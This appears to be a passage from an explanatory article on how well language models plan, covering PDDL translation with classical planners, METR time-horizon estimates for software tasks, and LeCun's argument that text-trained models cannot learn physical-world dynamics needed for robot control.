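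In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B had to name a fact that could never become true. It succeeded 57% of the time with written reasoning and 70% when the prompt listed everything reachable. When the model had to write a program to compute that list, its success rate fell to 35%, mostly because it encoded the problem incorrectly in the programs. Whenever a program produced the correct list, the final answer was right.

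These results don't necessarily conflict with the high scores in Corrêa and colleagues' test, because a valid plan needs only one route to the goal. A planner has to rule out every route to show that none exists, which may be why o1-preview did badly on impossible goals. Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 27 billion weights, so the strongest current models may not share this weakness.

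### Writing the problem instead of the plan

A language model can also translate the task into PDDL and let a classical planner solve it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, using error messages from the planning software to repair the translation. The table gives success rates in percent on PlanBench problems.

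| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21 | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| Logistics | 49 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but didn't help Gemini 3 Flash. On hard Sokoban problems, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 76% to 68% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. Another language model graded the PlanBench answers, and its grades for the same answers varied by several percentage points between runs, but this variation can't explain the large gains.

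Language models seem to handle large problems better when they translate them for a classical planner than when they write the plan themselves. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks. Without translation, each model solved at most 20% of the problems with 30 blocks. As a translator, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on problems with up to 100 blocks, but the classical planner often failed on the largest ones, so the researchers counted a correct translation as a success even without a plan. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, the classical planners solved only 26 to 29 of the 45 Blocksworld problems.

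A short description can produce an enormous PDDL file, such as a sentence saying that there are 10,000 blocks and that all the even-numbered ones form a single stack. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model write a short Python program that generates the file. With this method, the strongest models they tested made no errors at any problem size in the main tests and used much less written reasoning on large problems.

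If a language model mistranslates a goal, a correct solver can't fix the error and may find a flawless plan for the wrong goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video-game testers had written in everyday language. Every model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%.

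### Longer tasks in software and research

Real projects rarely come with a complete list of actions and their effects. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress on such projects by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a software time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

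Equal ratios of human working time don't represent equal progress by AI models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Human working time is also only a rough guide to how far ahead a model must plan to complete a task.

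The gains have continued. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published the same month, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models tested on real work tasks met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for its own employees.

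A programming agent can divide a project into subgoals, run a test after each one, and restore an earlier version if something breaks. This makes it easy to check intermediate steps as well as the final result. An evaluation design has no such test, so both training and planning have less feedback to use.

It is less clear that agents need a separate structure for tracking subgoals. Huang and colleagues gave their models files for unexplored states, visited states, dead ends and possible answers. For seven of the eight models that could use the files, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary written reasoning. Those models were small or medium-sized, and managing the files may have made the task harder for them.

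### LeCun's objection and the physical world

LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI, a company that builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun argues language models handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. He thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The results on planning problems are strong evidence against the claim that a text predictor can't carry out long plans, but they reveal little about whether text can teach a model how objects move. A PDDL file lists every relevant fact and every effect of every action, so the model doesn't have to discover them. People have also already chosen the abstract states. In LeCun's example of a trip to Paris, "take a taxi to the airport" is a step people already describe in words, but almost no text describes the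 leg movements needed to reach the taxi.

Exact symbols also let a validator catch a language model's mistakes, such as predicting the wrong effect for an action, before the plan runs. The validator can enforce a hard constraint by rejecting every plan that breaks it, and reinforcement learning can use it to score millions of attempts with little compute.

A robot has no such validator for pouring rice or grasping a cup. It could check a plan in a learned world model, but a search can pick a plan that works only because of the model's errors. It could use a simulator, but as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, someone has to write the simulator too. It could also try the plan on the real objects, which is slow and may spill the rice. Before any of these checks, the robot has to turn camera images into symbols, and vision-language models still often miss relations between objects.

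Speed is another obstacle. o1-preview took about 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, while a robot arm needs new commands many times a second. Newer models may be faster, but a language model that reasons in text is still better suited to choosing subgoals for a faster controller than to controlling the joints itself. The model must then choose subgoals that the controller can reach from the robot's current position, and which ones are reachable depends on details, such as the grip on the cup, that a written description of the scene may leave out.
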